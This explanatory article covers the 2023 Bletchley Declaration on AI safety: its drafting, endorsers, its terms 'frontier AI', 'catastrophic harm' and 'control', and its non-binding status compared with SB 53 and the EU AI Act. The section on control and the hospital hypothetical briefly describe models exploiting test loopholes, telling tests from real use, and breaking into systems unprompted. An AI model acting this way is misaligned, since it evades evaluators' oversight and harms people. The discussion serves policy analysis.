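# The Bletchley Declaration on AI safety: text, signatories and significance

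## How the declaration was agreed, and by whom

The Bletchley Declaration is a short statement on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to it on 1 November 2023, the first day of the AI Safety Summit. The UK hosted this two-day meeting of governments, companies and researchers at Bletchley Park, its wartime codebreaking centre. The declaration has no legal force and mainly concerns "frontier" AI, roughly the most capable models of the day. Both the United States and China endorsed it, and most of the headlines were about this, as Hall and Ray (2023) observed in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*.

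### From ChatGPT to Bletchley Park

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, a few weeks after Rishi Sunak became British prime minister. By early 2023 about 100 million people were using it every month. In a white paper that March, Sunak's government called it "premature" to regulate the models behind such products, as recounted in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025).

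Some people in the field were already asking for much more. That same month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter whose signatories wanted a six-month pause on training runs larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Elon Musk signed it, as did Ian Hogarth, a British tech entrepreneur whom Sunak soon afterwards put in charge of a government taskforce on AI. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence letter whose signatories ranked the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies developing the technology.

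Those three executives, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, had met Sunak in Downing Street six days earlier. According to the UK government's note *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed "joint action" on safe AI and how to govern it. Ritchie and colleagues add that the executives talked to Sunak about how severe the risk to humanity's survival might be, and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. That detail comes from press reporting a year later, so it deserves some care, but the timing fits, since Sunak announced the summit in June. A House of Lords committee had already suggested in 2018 that London host a global AI summit.

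Sunak sought President Joe Biden's backing before going ahead, on a visit to Washington that same June. Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) presented this as a sign of Britain's junior status. Little happened in public until 10 August, when the government named the official Jonathan Black and the tech investor Matt Clifford as special representatives to prepare the meeting. The law firm Akin Gump's *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023) noted that at that point the summit had no date or final guest list, and that it was undecided whether China could come.

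### The dispute over inviting China

James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, confirmed on 19 September that China had been invited to Sunak's AI summit, as Hughes (2023) reported in *China invited to Sunak's AI summit despite Westminster spy row*. Cleverly said Britain could not protect its public from AI risks if it left out one of the leading AI nations. News had broken the week before that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for Beijing, which the researcher denied. According to HuffPost UK, some Conservative members of parliament wanted the government to formally classify China as a "threat", but Sunak would only call it an "epoch-defining challenge".

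The most vocal opponent of inviting China was Sunak's predecessor, Liz Truss, who wrote to him a week before the summit asking him to withdraw the invitation. *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together* quotes her argument that Beijing sees AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security". In 2020 Oliver Dowden, who was Sunak's deputy by the time of the summit, had ordered the Chinese company Huawei's equipment out of Britain's 5G networks, and Truss thought the same reasoning should have kept China off the guest list.

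Sunak replied in a speech on 26 October that there could be no serious AI strategy "without at least trying to engage all of the world's leading AI powers" (quoted in Henshall (2023), *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*). According to Ritchie and colleagues, the organisers felt that any agreement without China would mean far less, and they were not sure that China would accept. The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Truss worried about whether Beijing would keep to rules on AI, which is a strong objection to a treaty but a weaker one to a statement that contains no rules.

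Clifford later said in an interview, ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford*, that an international conversation on governing AI "wasn't credible" without at least inviting China, and that the British team found themselves "pushing on an open door" when they went to Beijing. Their hosts at the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute, worked from much the same list of dangers as Western safety researchers, including AI systems that copy themselves and help with biological or nuclear weapons. Clifford also acknowledged that including everyone limited what could be agreed. The British planned a global agreement, which became the declaration and which they expected to be "thin", and a thicker one among Western countries.

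Clifford thought the timing mattered too. American export controls on advanced chips had left Chinese developers feeling behind, which gave Beijing a reason to talk, and he doubted that even this much would have been possible by the following May. This is the organiser's account of his own work, and nobody can test what would have happened later, but he probably wasn't trying to inflate the result, since he called it thin.

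On the morning of 1 November, Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, and Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, spoke from the same stage. Raimondo told the delegates that countries would compete but had to look for "global solutions to global problems". Wu called for cooperation against the unintended harms of frontier models, and the Chinese delegation asked for developing countries to have more say in how the world governs AI, according to *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, from the state news agency Xinhua. Wu also defended the open release of AI models and said that "all nations have the right to develop and use artificial intelligence technology". Bill Drexel, a security analyst whom Henshall interviewed, took this as a complaint about the chip controls, which Washington had tightened two weeks earlier. Drexel warned against reading the summit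 as a sign that the two powers were growing closer on AI. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative was more hopeful, and pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on nuclear non-proliferation while on bad terms about nearly everything else.

### How governments settled the text

Most of what is known about the drafting comes from a leak. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) described a draft dated 16 October that the British had circulated to the countries attending. Officials hoped to have final wording by 25 October. The European Commission wanted a process for international work on frontier AI safety, and wanted any common approach to fit the EU's AI legislation, which was nearly complete.

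Several of the leaked phrases have counterparts in the published text, and comparing them shows some of what changed in the final two weeks.

| Draft of 16 October | Published text of 1 November |
| --- | --- |
| "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| AI systems that "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
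| "unusually powerful and potentially dangerous" | "unusually powerful and potentially harmful" |

The final text kept "catastrophic", the word Sunak was pushing for, but "dangerous" appears nowhere in it. The bigger loss is in the third row, where the draft described AI systems trying to gain influence and the final text uses a much more neutral phrase. It is unclear who asked for these changes. The change from "dangerous" to "harmful" may have come late, because the British press release of 1 November still has the older wording.

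The Commission's second request had less effect on the declaration. In the published text, governments twice allow for differences in "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". This wording suited the EU, which was about to pass a law, and equally suited Britain, since Sunak had said the week before that he would not rush to regulate.

It is unclear whether the drafters met their target of 25 October, but they had almost certainly finished before the summit began. The government released the declaration on the opening day, with a statement in which Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, looked forward to the two days of discussions ahead. The debates at Bletchley Park therefore had little chance to shape the text.

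### Who endorsed it

| Region | Countries |
| --- | --- |
| Africa | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda |
| Asia and the Pacific | Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, the Philippines, Republic of Korea, Singapore |
| Europe | France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom; also the European Union |
| Middle East | Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
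| North America | Canada, United States |
| South America | Brazil, Chile |

Russia is the most obvious absence. Argentina, Mexico and South Africa are also missing, so four of the nineteen countries in the G20 group of large economies did not take part. Only six EU member states took part in their own name. Three African countries took part. Hall and Ray credited the British with inviting governments from the Global South but found that the region's researchers and civil society were poorly represented. Participants from outside government learned of their invitations a month or less before the summit, and a British visa took three weeks on average.

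Many heads of government did not attend the summit, though their countries endorsed the text. Biden sent Vice President Kamala Harris, and Giorgia Meloni of Italy was the only other leader from the G7 group of rich democracies to join Sunak in person.

The declaration's official page, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), has no signatures and ends with an alphabetical list under the words "The countries represented were". People often speak of "signatories" all the same, and in the *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) told the closing session that every nation present had signed. "Endorse" is the safer verb, and the British press release uses both "endorse" and "signed".

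That list has also caused confusion about the number of countries. It has 29 entries, which are 28 countries and the European Union, listed between China and France. Henshall counted all 29 as countries. The UK government's press release, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), is inconsistent, referring to 28 countries "including" the EU near the top and 28 countries "as well as the EU" a few lines later. Hall and Ray wrote that 27 countries came to Bletchley Park, probably because they left out the host.

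New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024, almost a year after the summit, bringing the total to 29 countries plus the EU. Judith Collins, the minister responsible, called the declaration "an important international agreement" in *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety*.

### What the summit produced besides the declaration

In his closing speech, Sunak listed four achievements: the declaration, a scientific report, an agreement on testing AI models and a promise of more summits. Later writers have often confused these. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), for example, wrongly credited 28 governments with a joint commitment to safety tests before release.

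A much smaller group backed the testing agreement, Clifford's thicker layer, on 2 November, the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement from the chair of that session, lists ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Republic of Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the EU. It also lists ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Eighteen countries that had endorsed the declaration a day earlier, including India and Brazil, are not listed.

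The participants agreed that developers and governments should test new models for dangers to national security, public safety and society, before and after release. Governments would "plan, depending on their circumstances" to build the skills to do so, and to share results where they safely could. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes a stronger promise, with the same participants agreeing outright to "state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release.

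China did not back the testing statement, and its technology ministry would not explain why. A day later, the ministry disclosed that Wu had attended the leaders' meeting on 2 November, although the British had not listed him and he was missing from the group photograph. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) offers possible reasons for the silence. Dowden had said that some sessions were for "like-minded countries" and might not be appropriate for China, and Wu was junior in rank to the others in the room.

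Also on the second day, all the countries present agreed to support a "State of the Science" report reviewing what frontier AI can do and what risks it brings. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, would chair the review. Sunak compared it to the UN's climate panel and said that every country would nominate experts. In the declaration itself, governments promise only to support an international "network of scientific research", with no mention of a report.

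Nor do they mention AI safety institutes. An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The argument for having one was that, until then, only the companies that made new models were checking them for danger, which Sunak called "marking their own homework". He announced the British institute in the week before the summit and launched it on 2 November, building it from Hogarth's taskforce. Its first job was to have tests ready for the models due in 2024. Raimondo announced an American institute on 1 November, the same day as the declaration. One British think-tank director told Bloomberg that the timing was "insensitive" to a host who wanted to show the UK in the lead, while a British official said Washington had shared its plans months before.

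## What the text means by frontier AI, catastrophic harm and control

The declaration on the UK government's website has ten paragraphs and a little over 1,100 words. It first mentions the "frontier" after more than 300 words.

| Paragraphs | Subject | How much concerns frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2 | Opportunities | None |
| 3 | Everyday risks, such as bias and loss of privacy | None |
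| 4 | Frontier risks | All |
| 5–6 | International cooperation | One sentence in eight |
| 7 | Responsibility, above all that of developers | Nearly all |
| 8–10 | Agenda, research and further meetings | Most |

Roughly half of the text is about AI in general. The governments open with what AI could do for health, education, food security and clean energy, then list their worries about it. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024) compared these worries with earlier agreements and found only one new item, manipulated or deceptive content. The rest were already in agreements such as the 2019 AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The G20 later endorsed those principles.

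The familiar half of the declaration probably made agreement easier. China, India and Brazil belong to the G20, so they had already accepted most of the list. Kenya and Rwanda may have cared more about the lines on the "digital divide" and on helping developing countries build up their own AI than about anything on frontier AI. The UK government's summary of the summit called the declaration a consensus on "the opportunities and risks of AI", putting opportunities first. Most of the new material is in the six sentences of the fourth paragraph.

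### The definition of frontier AI

The governments' definition of frontier AI begins with "highly capable general-purpose AI models, including foundation models". A general-purpose model can do many unrelated jobs, such as translating and writing code, and a foundation model is one that other developers can adapt to their own needs. The definition gives no measure for "highly capable". The models need only be ones that "could perform a wide variety of tasks", however people use them. This was a change for Britain, whose government had said in a 2022 paper, quoted by Ritchie and colleagues, that it wanted to "regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself".

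The definition also includes, between dashes, "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". Narrow AI does one kind of job. Without the word "relevant", the definition would cover a biased recruitment tool, but the declaration does not explain what "relevant" means.

The last part of the definition comes closest to a threshold. Frontier models are those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". But the Declaration does not specify whether "today" means the date it was issued or the date the definition is applied.

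An open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) released in 2026 might trail that year's best models by several months but outperform every model from 2023. It would be frontier AI if "today" in the definition means 1 November 2023, but not if it means the day someone applies the definition.

The wording favours the first reading. A model can exceed the most advanced models of its own day only at the moment of its release, so "match or exceed" makes most sense if the governments were setting a fixed baseline and looking ahead to later models. But by 2026 a great many models, some of them cheap, have passed that baseline, so it no longer separates the frontier from most of the industry.

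The second reading is closer to ordinary usage. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the scientific review that governments commissioned at Bletchley Park, cites the declaration and concentrates on the most capable systems of its own time. However, older models can also be dangerous. In CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike says attackers get good results from older open models such as the Chinese-made DeepSeek because "the safeguards are easy to overcome". Nobody can recall such a model after its release, and its developer cannot monitor how people use it. The second reading would exclude some of the models that criminals now use, so the first, though untidy, fits the declaration's purpose better. No court or committee is responsible for deciding between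 them.

A biological design tool, which learns from biological data and proposes, for example, new proteins, is harder to classify. Some of those proteins could be toxins, so the clause on narrow AI seems to cover it. But the dashes in the sentence make it unclear whether such a tool must also match "today's most advanced models". If it must, the comparison is odd, because a protein design tool is better than a chatbot at designing proteins but worse at everything else. If it need not, even a simple tool qualifies if it could cause harm.

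There is a case for including simple tools in the definition of frontier AI. Bengio and colleagues describe an early demonstration in which researchers took a tool for making molecules less toxic and, with trivial changes, used it to make them more toxic. They also cite a survey that rated 23% of the best-performing biological tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. A separate survey of 375 tools found that only 3% had any safeguards.

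Experts disagree on how to classify these tools. Bengio and colleagues count the broader ones as general-purpose AI because scientists can adapt them to many tasks. That would put them under the first clause of the declaration's definition. Ritchie and colleagues treat them as a different problem, and want a regulator for the most advanced AI and separate defensive measures against the risks of biological design.

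Five weeks after the summit, EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act. Under the Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a danger of large-scale harm, if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. Christodorescu and colleagues note that the model's size and its number of business users also count. A developer can calculate its own total, which does not depend on the date. Whether the open-weight model of 2026 exceeds the threshold depends on its training run, regardless of how it ranks against other models. The biological tool will usually fall below the threshold, and it may not count as general-purpose.

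But computing power is only an indirect measure of capability. According to Bengio and colleagues, recent gains have come increasingly from refining models after their initial training and from letting them compute for longer before they answer. Computing power spent on answers does not count towards the training total, so a newer model below the training threshold can outperform an older one above it. The Bletchley definition rightly uses capability instead, but the governments gave no way to measure it.

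It may not be possible to measure capability on one scale. Bengio and colleagues call current abilities "jagged", since the same system can answer expert questions in science yet fail to count the objects in a picture. Tests before release are also poor guides to what a model can do afterwards. By adding software around some models, outside groups have reportedly got more hacking ability out of them than the original tests found. And if the frontier moves, a company can drop out of the category just because a rival has released something better. In the drafters' defence, they wanted to describe models that did not exist yet, and in 2023 any exact figure would have been partly a guess.

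### "Serious, even catastrophic, harm"

The most quoted sentence of the declaration begins "There is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". The word "even" marks catastrophic harm as the most severe part of a range that starts at "serious". The governments said such harm could happen, but they gave no probability or date and did not claim that any 2023 model could cause it. They also did not define "catastrophic", so the declaration has no threshold for it, such as a number of deaths or a level of economic loss.

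The harm may be "either deliberate or unintentional", which matches the two sources of risk the governments name earlier in the paragraph, misuse and problems of control. A terrorist who used a model to help design a virus would be doing deliberate harm. If a model damaged a power grid while carrying out an unrelated task, the harm would be unintentional, though it could be just as great.

The governments are "especially concerned" about two domains, cybersecurity and biotechnology. Disinformation comes in a separate clause, as an example of an existing risk that frontier AI "may amplify", and nothing in the paragraph suggests that anyone thought it could be catastrophic by itself. All three are examples, since the governments introduced them with "such as". They did not list chemical or nuclear weapons, although the G7 had included them in a code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023.

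The Statement on AI Risk, a one-sentence letter published in May 2023, warned of extinction from AI but did not explain how it might happen. Its signatories signed as individuals. Sunak shared the letter online and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". Five months later, his and the other governments agreed the Bletchley Declaration, which refers to "catastrophic" harm rather than extinction and does not rank AI against other risks. The Declaration is more specific than the letter about how the harm might arise, and much more cautious about how severe it could be.

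Some press coverage described the declaration's warning too broadly. Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) reported that the countries had all agreed that AI "poses a potentially catastrophic risk to humanity". The word "humanity" is not in the text, and the sentence about catastrophic harm covers only "the most significant capabilities" of frontier models, which is much narrower than AI in general. Saying that 28 governments called AI an existential threat is a greater overstatement, since neither "existential" nor "extinction" appears in the declaration. Silicon UK also called it the first international declaration on AI, but dozens of countries had adopted the OECD principles years earlier.

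### Issues of control

The declaration also warns of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". In AI research, alignment means getting a system to do what people want. It can fail in ordinary ways, as when a developer rewards a model for passing tests and the model learns to exploit loopholes in them. The failure that worries researchers most is a capable system working towards a goal that nobody gave it, with nobody able to stop it. The phrase covers both, so a minister who found the second idea far-fetched could endorse the text with only the first in mind.

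The governments put these issues down partly to ignorance, because the capabilities "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict".

The reference to alignment was surprising in a text that China, India and Saudi Arabia endorsed, even though the wording was milder than in the October draft. The term came from a small research field. Earlier agreements had asked for human oversight, which assumes that people can oversee the system. Christodorescu and colleagues list the risk from a lack of understanding and control among the declaration's distinguishing features. The G7 had come close in its code of conduct, which named "self-replication" among the risks developers should look for, but its members are all rich democracies.

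British politicians had quickly changed their minds about catastrophic risks from AI. In 2018 a House of Lords committee considered "superintelligent machines which far surpass our own cognitive abilities" and concluded that the real risks were "far more mundane", as Ritchie and colleagues recount. Even in 2021, the government's national AI strategy was mostly about bias, transparency and jobs, and discussed catastrophic risks only in a section near the end.

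In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems still lacked the abilities they would need to escape human control, but that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so testers could miss dangerous abilities. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each had models reach live systems during security tests that summer. Most of these models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. These incidents fit the Declaration's phrase "unintended issues of control" fairly well, though they fall far short of a permanent loss of human control.

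### Present harms and future ones

When the Statement on AI Risk came out, Human Rights Watch and other critics wanted scientists to work on the known risks of AI rather than be distracted by speculative ones. Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, objected that some of the people warning about the risk had put billions of dollars into the companies concerned. Algorithms that wrongly turn down job applicants or benefit claims are hurting people now, and a summit on hypothetical catastrophes takes some of ministers' limited attention away from those people.

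Dan Hendrycks, who runs the non-profit that published the Statement, replied that societies can manage several risks at once. The governments reply in much the same way in the declaration's third paragraph. Before discussing frontier AI, they call human rights, fairness, privacy and other issues "critically important" and affirm the "necessity and urgency" of dealing with them.

The declaration gives frontier risks priority over everyday harms, whatever it says about their importance. It calls understanding frontier risks "especially urgent", and the agenda near the end covers only "frontier AI risk". For everyday harms, the governments mostly welcome work that was already going on elsewhere. This ranking is easier to defend in light of what came before. Everyday harms had dominated British policy for years and were already covered by the OECD principles and a UNESCO recommendation on AI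 ethics, while almost nothing similar existed for frontier risks.

This doesn't settle whether everyday harms received less attention as a result, but one later change gives the critics some support. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but Bengio and colleagues dropped these topics from the 2026 edition to concentrate on frontier risks. They cite the declaration in explaining this focus and expect a new UN scientific panel to look at the broader concerns.

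### The named dangers in 2026

By late 2026 there was a fair amount of evidence on whether the governments had picked the right dangers. The evidence does not show that the declaration made anyone safer, because attacks can rise or fall for many reasons.

Cybersecurity is the clearest case. In their February report, Bengio and colleagues found strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored hackers were using AI. In one competition, an AI system working alone found 77% of the flaws that organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025, an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of a break-in. But Bengio and colleagues could not tell whether AI had made attacks more common or more severe overall, and they knew of no real attack that AI had carried out by itself from start to finish.

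In September 2026, Martin wrote that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. That was out of date by 24 November, when the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, warned of "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, as reported by Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Security teams test their own defences with software in which an AI model looks for weaknesses and tries to exploit them. Attackers had paired this software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission in October.

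CyberScoop reports an example from Loui involving a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker chose the target and asked the model to find a way in, without telling it where to look. Within 90 minutes, the model had found a flaw and exploited it.

The NCSC said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but exploited no new weaknesses, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. The damage ranged from outages to hackers getting inside the victims' systems. That is serious but well short of catastrophic. A week later the agency sounded more worried, after two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute (the former AI Safety Institute). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the NCSC calling this "a significant step up in cyber capability".

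The evidence on biotechnology mostly concerns what models can do rather than what people have done with them. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology lab procedures. Other researchers used a biological model to generate a heavily modified virus from scratch, although it infects only bacteria. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Earlier experiments found that models gave people little or no help, while a more recent one found substantial help on harmless tasks that resemble parts of making a weapon. An attacker would still need equipment and materials, which some experts think rem
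ains the main obstacle. Direct tests could break the law or a weapons treaty, so researchers mostly use substitute tasks.

The evidence on disinformation is weaker. In experiments, AI-generated text can change people's beliefs as effectively as text written by people. As of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues had found documented cases of real-world manipulation with AI but did not think it was widespread. Labelling content as AI-generated, a popular remedy, has not been effective at reducing its influence.

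## What it asks of developers and governments, and why none of it binds

In the sixth paragraph of the declaration, the governments write that all actors "have a role to play" in AI safety. They list nations, international bodies, companies, civil society and academia, who "will need to work together", but here they assign no specific duty to any of them.

The seventh paragraph singles out the developers of frontier AI, who it says have a "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems. They should meet it "through systems for safety testing, through evaluations, and by other appropriate measures". An evaluation measures what a model can do, such as how much of a cyberattack it can carry out. The declaration does not specify who should run the tests, whether a model has to pass before release or what happens if it fails. It also gives no reason for singling developers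 out, though an obvious one is that only the developer can retrain a model, restrict it or decide not to release it.

The Bletchley Declaration is even weaker on transparency. Its signatories only "encourage" transparency, address "all relevant actors" rather than developers, and want it to be "context-appropriate". The request covers "plans to measure, monitor and mitigate potentially harmful capabilities", so a company could comply by publishing its testing plan while keeping every result secret. The agenda near the end also lists transparency by developers among the things national policies should include, and a government could cite this to support making it compulsory.

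No company endorsed any of this. The governments were describing the responsibilities of businesses that had not agreed to the text.

### Verbs, promises and qualifiers

The verbs show how much the governments took on. The counts below include only main verbs with the governments as their subject.

| Verb | Uses | Example | What a government takes on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Affirm, reaffirm | 6 | Frontier developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" | A public statement of opinion |
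| Recognise | 2 | Countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach | Acceptance that a point is fair |
| Welcome, note | 5 | Earlier international work on AI | Nothing |
| Encourage | 1 | Developers and others should be transparent | A request to somebody else |
| Resolve | 4 | Governments will support a research network | A stated intention about its own conduct |

The governments use "resolve" four times in the declaration, each time to promise cooperation, discussions or research rather than restrictions. They use "must" once, in "safety must be considered across the AI lifecycle", without saying who has to consider it.

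Anyone wanting to hold the governments to their word could check four things. The easiest is whether they meet again, although "look forward to meeting again in 2024" uses one of the weakest verbs in the text. They also resolved to support an international research network. It would be easy to check whether the network exists, but "support" could mean funding or only verbal endorsement. The agenda also includes a "shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" of the risks, for which a joint report would be fair evidence, and "risk-based policies across our countries". The policies are the hardest to check because the governments set no date or minimum, and a minister could call almost any policy risk-based.

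The declaration also qualifies its commitments. The word "appropriate" occurs nine times, five of them in the phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate". The most telling use is in the fifth paragraph, where the governments resolve "to identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks. The qualifier applies only to acting, so each government decides whether to do so. The references to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks" have much the same effect, because a country without an AI law can say that its legal framework does not provide for action.

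Some of this is ordinary caution. Chile and India would struggle to pass the same law, and the EU can act only where its members have given it power, as a note at the end of the declaration acknowledges.

### Why it creates no legal duty

A text is binding if the governments meant to bind themselves under international law, as lawyers generally read the Vienna Convention of 1969, which sets the rules for treaties. Qualifiers do not by themselves make a text non-binding. The Paris Agreement on climate change is a treaty even though it refers to "different national circumstances". Title and format are not decisive either. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the minutes of a meeting between the foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia were a binding agreement, because the ministers had listed commitments that they accepted.

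The Bletchley governments almost certainly did not intend the declaration to be legally binding. British drafting guidance reserves words such as "shall", "agree" and "undertake" for treaties, and none of them appears in the declaration. It also has no clauses on ratification, withdrawal or disputes. The UK government published the text as a "policy paper" and, when New Zealand joined a year later, added one sentence to the web page to record it.

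Even a treaty would not have bound the developers directly, because treaties bind states. In Britain, Parliament has to pass a law before a treaty can create duties for a company. The developers' "particularly strong responsibility" could have become a legal duty only through legislation, and by 2026 California and the EU had passed some.

### What a developer owes after a serious incident

Suppose a Californian company discovers in September 2026 that one of its frontier models broke into a hospital's network without being told to, while doing routine work for a customer. The hospital loses its systems for a day and a patient dies. The company has worldwide revenue equivalent to €10 billion a year and also sells the model in Europe.

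| | Bletchley Declaration | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whom must the company tell? | Nobody | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| How soon? | No deadline | 15 days; 24 hours, to the police or a similar body, if more people are in imminent danger | 5 days for the break-in, 10 for the death |
| Largest fine for staying silent | None | $1 million per violation | €300 million |
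| What if nobody had been hurt? | No duty | Probably no duty | Still 5 days |

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must report when it loses control of a frontier model and somebody dies or is injured. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue can be fined for failing to report. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty, but the law sets no penalty if they ignore it. The law also exempts the reports from the state's public records act, so the public would not see them, although the state will publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027.

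Small changes to the facts can change what a company must report in California. If a criminal had told the model to attack the hospital, the company would not obviously have lost control of it. It would then have to report only a catastrophe, and one death is far below the legal threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

The European rules cover more kinds of incident. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents, as Digital Policy Alert explains in *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. A code of practice, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, sets deadlines that depend on the harm. A developer has two days if its model led to a serious and irreversible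 disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The hospital's systems came back, so the first deadline here is five days. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The code is voluntary, but reporting serious incidents is compulsory. The law firm act legal notes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that the Commission accepts the code as a way to show compliance with the Act, though companies may use other ways. Developers who break the rules intentionally or through negligence can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The Commission could not enforce any of this before 2 August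 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), so the date of an incident also matters.

Britain, which hosted the summit, has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, according to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. The report lists ten gaps, including the absence of mandatory incident reporting.

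### Is a declaration without duties hollow?

The case against the declaration is short. Only binding duties change what companies and governments do. The declaration contains none. Therefore it changed nothing.

The declaration contains no binding duties, so its effect on conduct depends on whether voluntary commitments can change it. There is decent support for the claim that only binding duties do. Developers are in a race, and a company that spends months on tests its rivals skip will fall behind unless the rivals have to run them too. When California's legislators passed SB 53, they found that some developers' reporting under the voluntary system was inconsistent and insufficient. *Do AI summits work?* (2026), a comment from the British think tank Chatham House, says that non-binding diplomatic efforts so far "shrink in the face of accelerating technology and growing tensions".

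According to the California finding, the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the practice of publishing safety frameworks, which many of them had promised to do at the Seoul summit in 2024. SB 53 made it a duty. Ministers told the UK Parliament that they had encouraged leading companies to publish their safety policies even earlier, in the run-up to Bletchley. Companies also let Britain's AI Security Institute test their models, although it has no legal power to demand them. Even Europe's five-day deadline comes from a voluntary code. Companies can therefore change their conduct without a binding duty, at least when the change is easy to make.

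A critic could accept all this and still give the declaration no credit. The institute and the published safety policies came from the British government's work around the summit, and the declaration mentions neither. Its influence on the wording of later laws is also doubtful. California's legislators list almost the same main dangers as the declaration (hacking, biological attacks and loss of control), but they cite a Californian working group and define frontier models by computing power. The most likely explanation is that both texts drew on the same researchers.

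Voluntary cooperation also lasts only as long as it suits the companies. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that such cooperation guarantees neither access to models before release nor disclosure of incidents. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Guardian report that British officials fear the institute could lose its early access to American models if the government creates a new regulator. If access depends on the government not regulating, the companies have a good deal of power over the government.

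Defenders of the declaration argue that a binding text would have lost the United States or China. This is very plausible for China, which stayed out of even the voluntary testing agreement a day later. An American president needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, and few people would have expected that in 2023. Chatham House considers any global agreement without the two countries a "non-starter".

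The other countries could arguably have gone ahead with whoever was willing. The United States did sign a binding AI treaty without China in September 2024, the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights. But that convention gives each country considerable choice in how it deals with private companies, which is where a frontier safety treaty would have to be strict. If getting the United States and China to endorse the declaration required a text without rules, their endorsement had some value as a shared description of the danger but did very little to restrain anyone.

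The argument that the declaration was hollow therefore fails as stated, because "only" is too strong. A weaker version, that companies and governments tend to drop voluntary promises once keeping them becomes expensive, is easier to defend. It doesn't show the declaration changed nothing, but it is a good reason to want laws as well.

### Britain's promise to legislate

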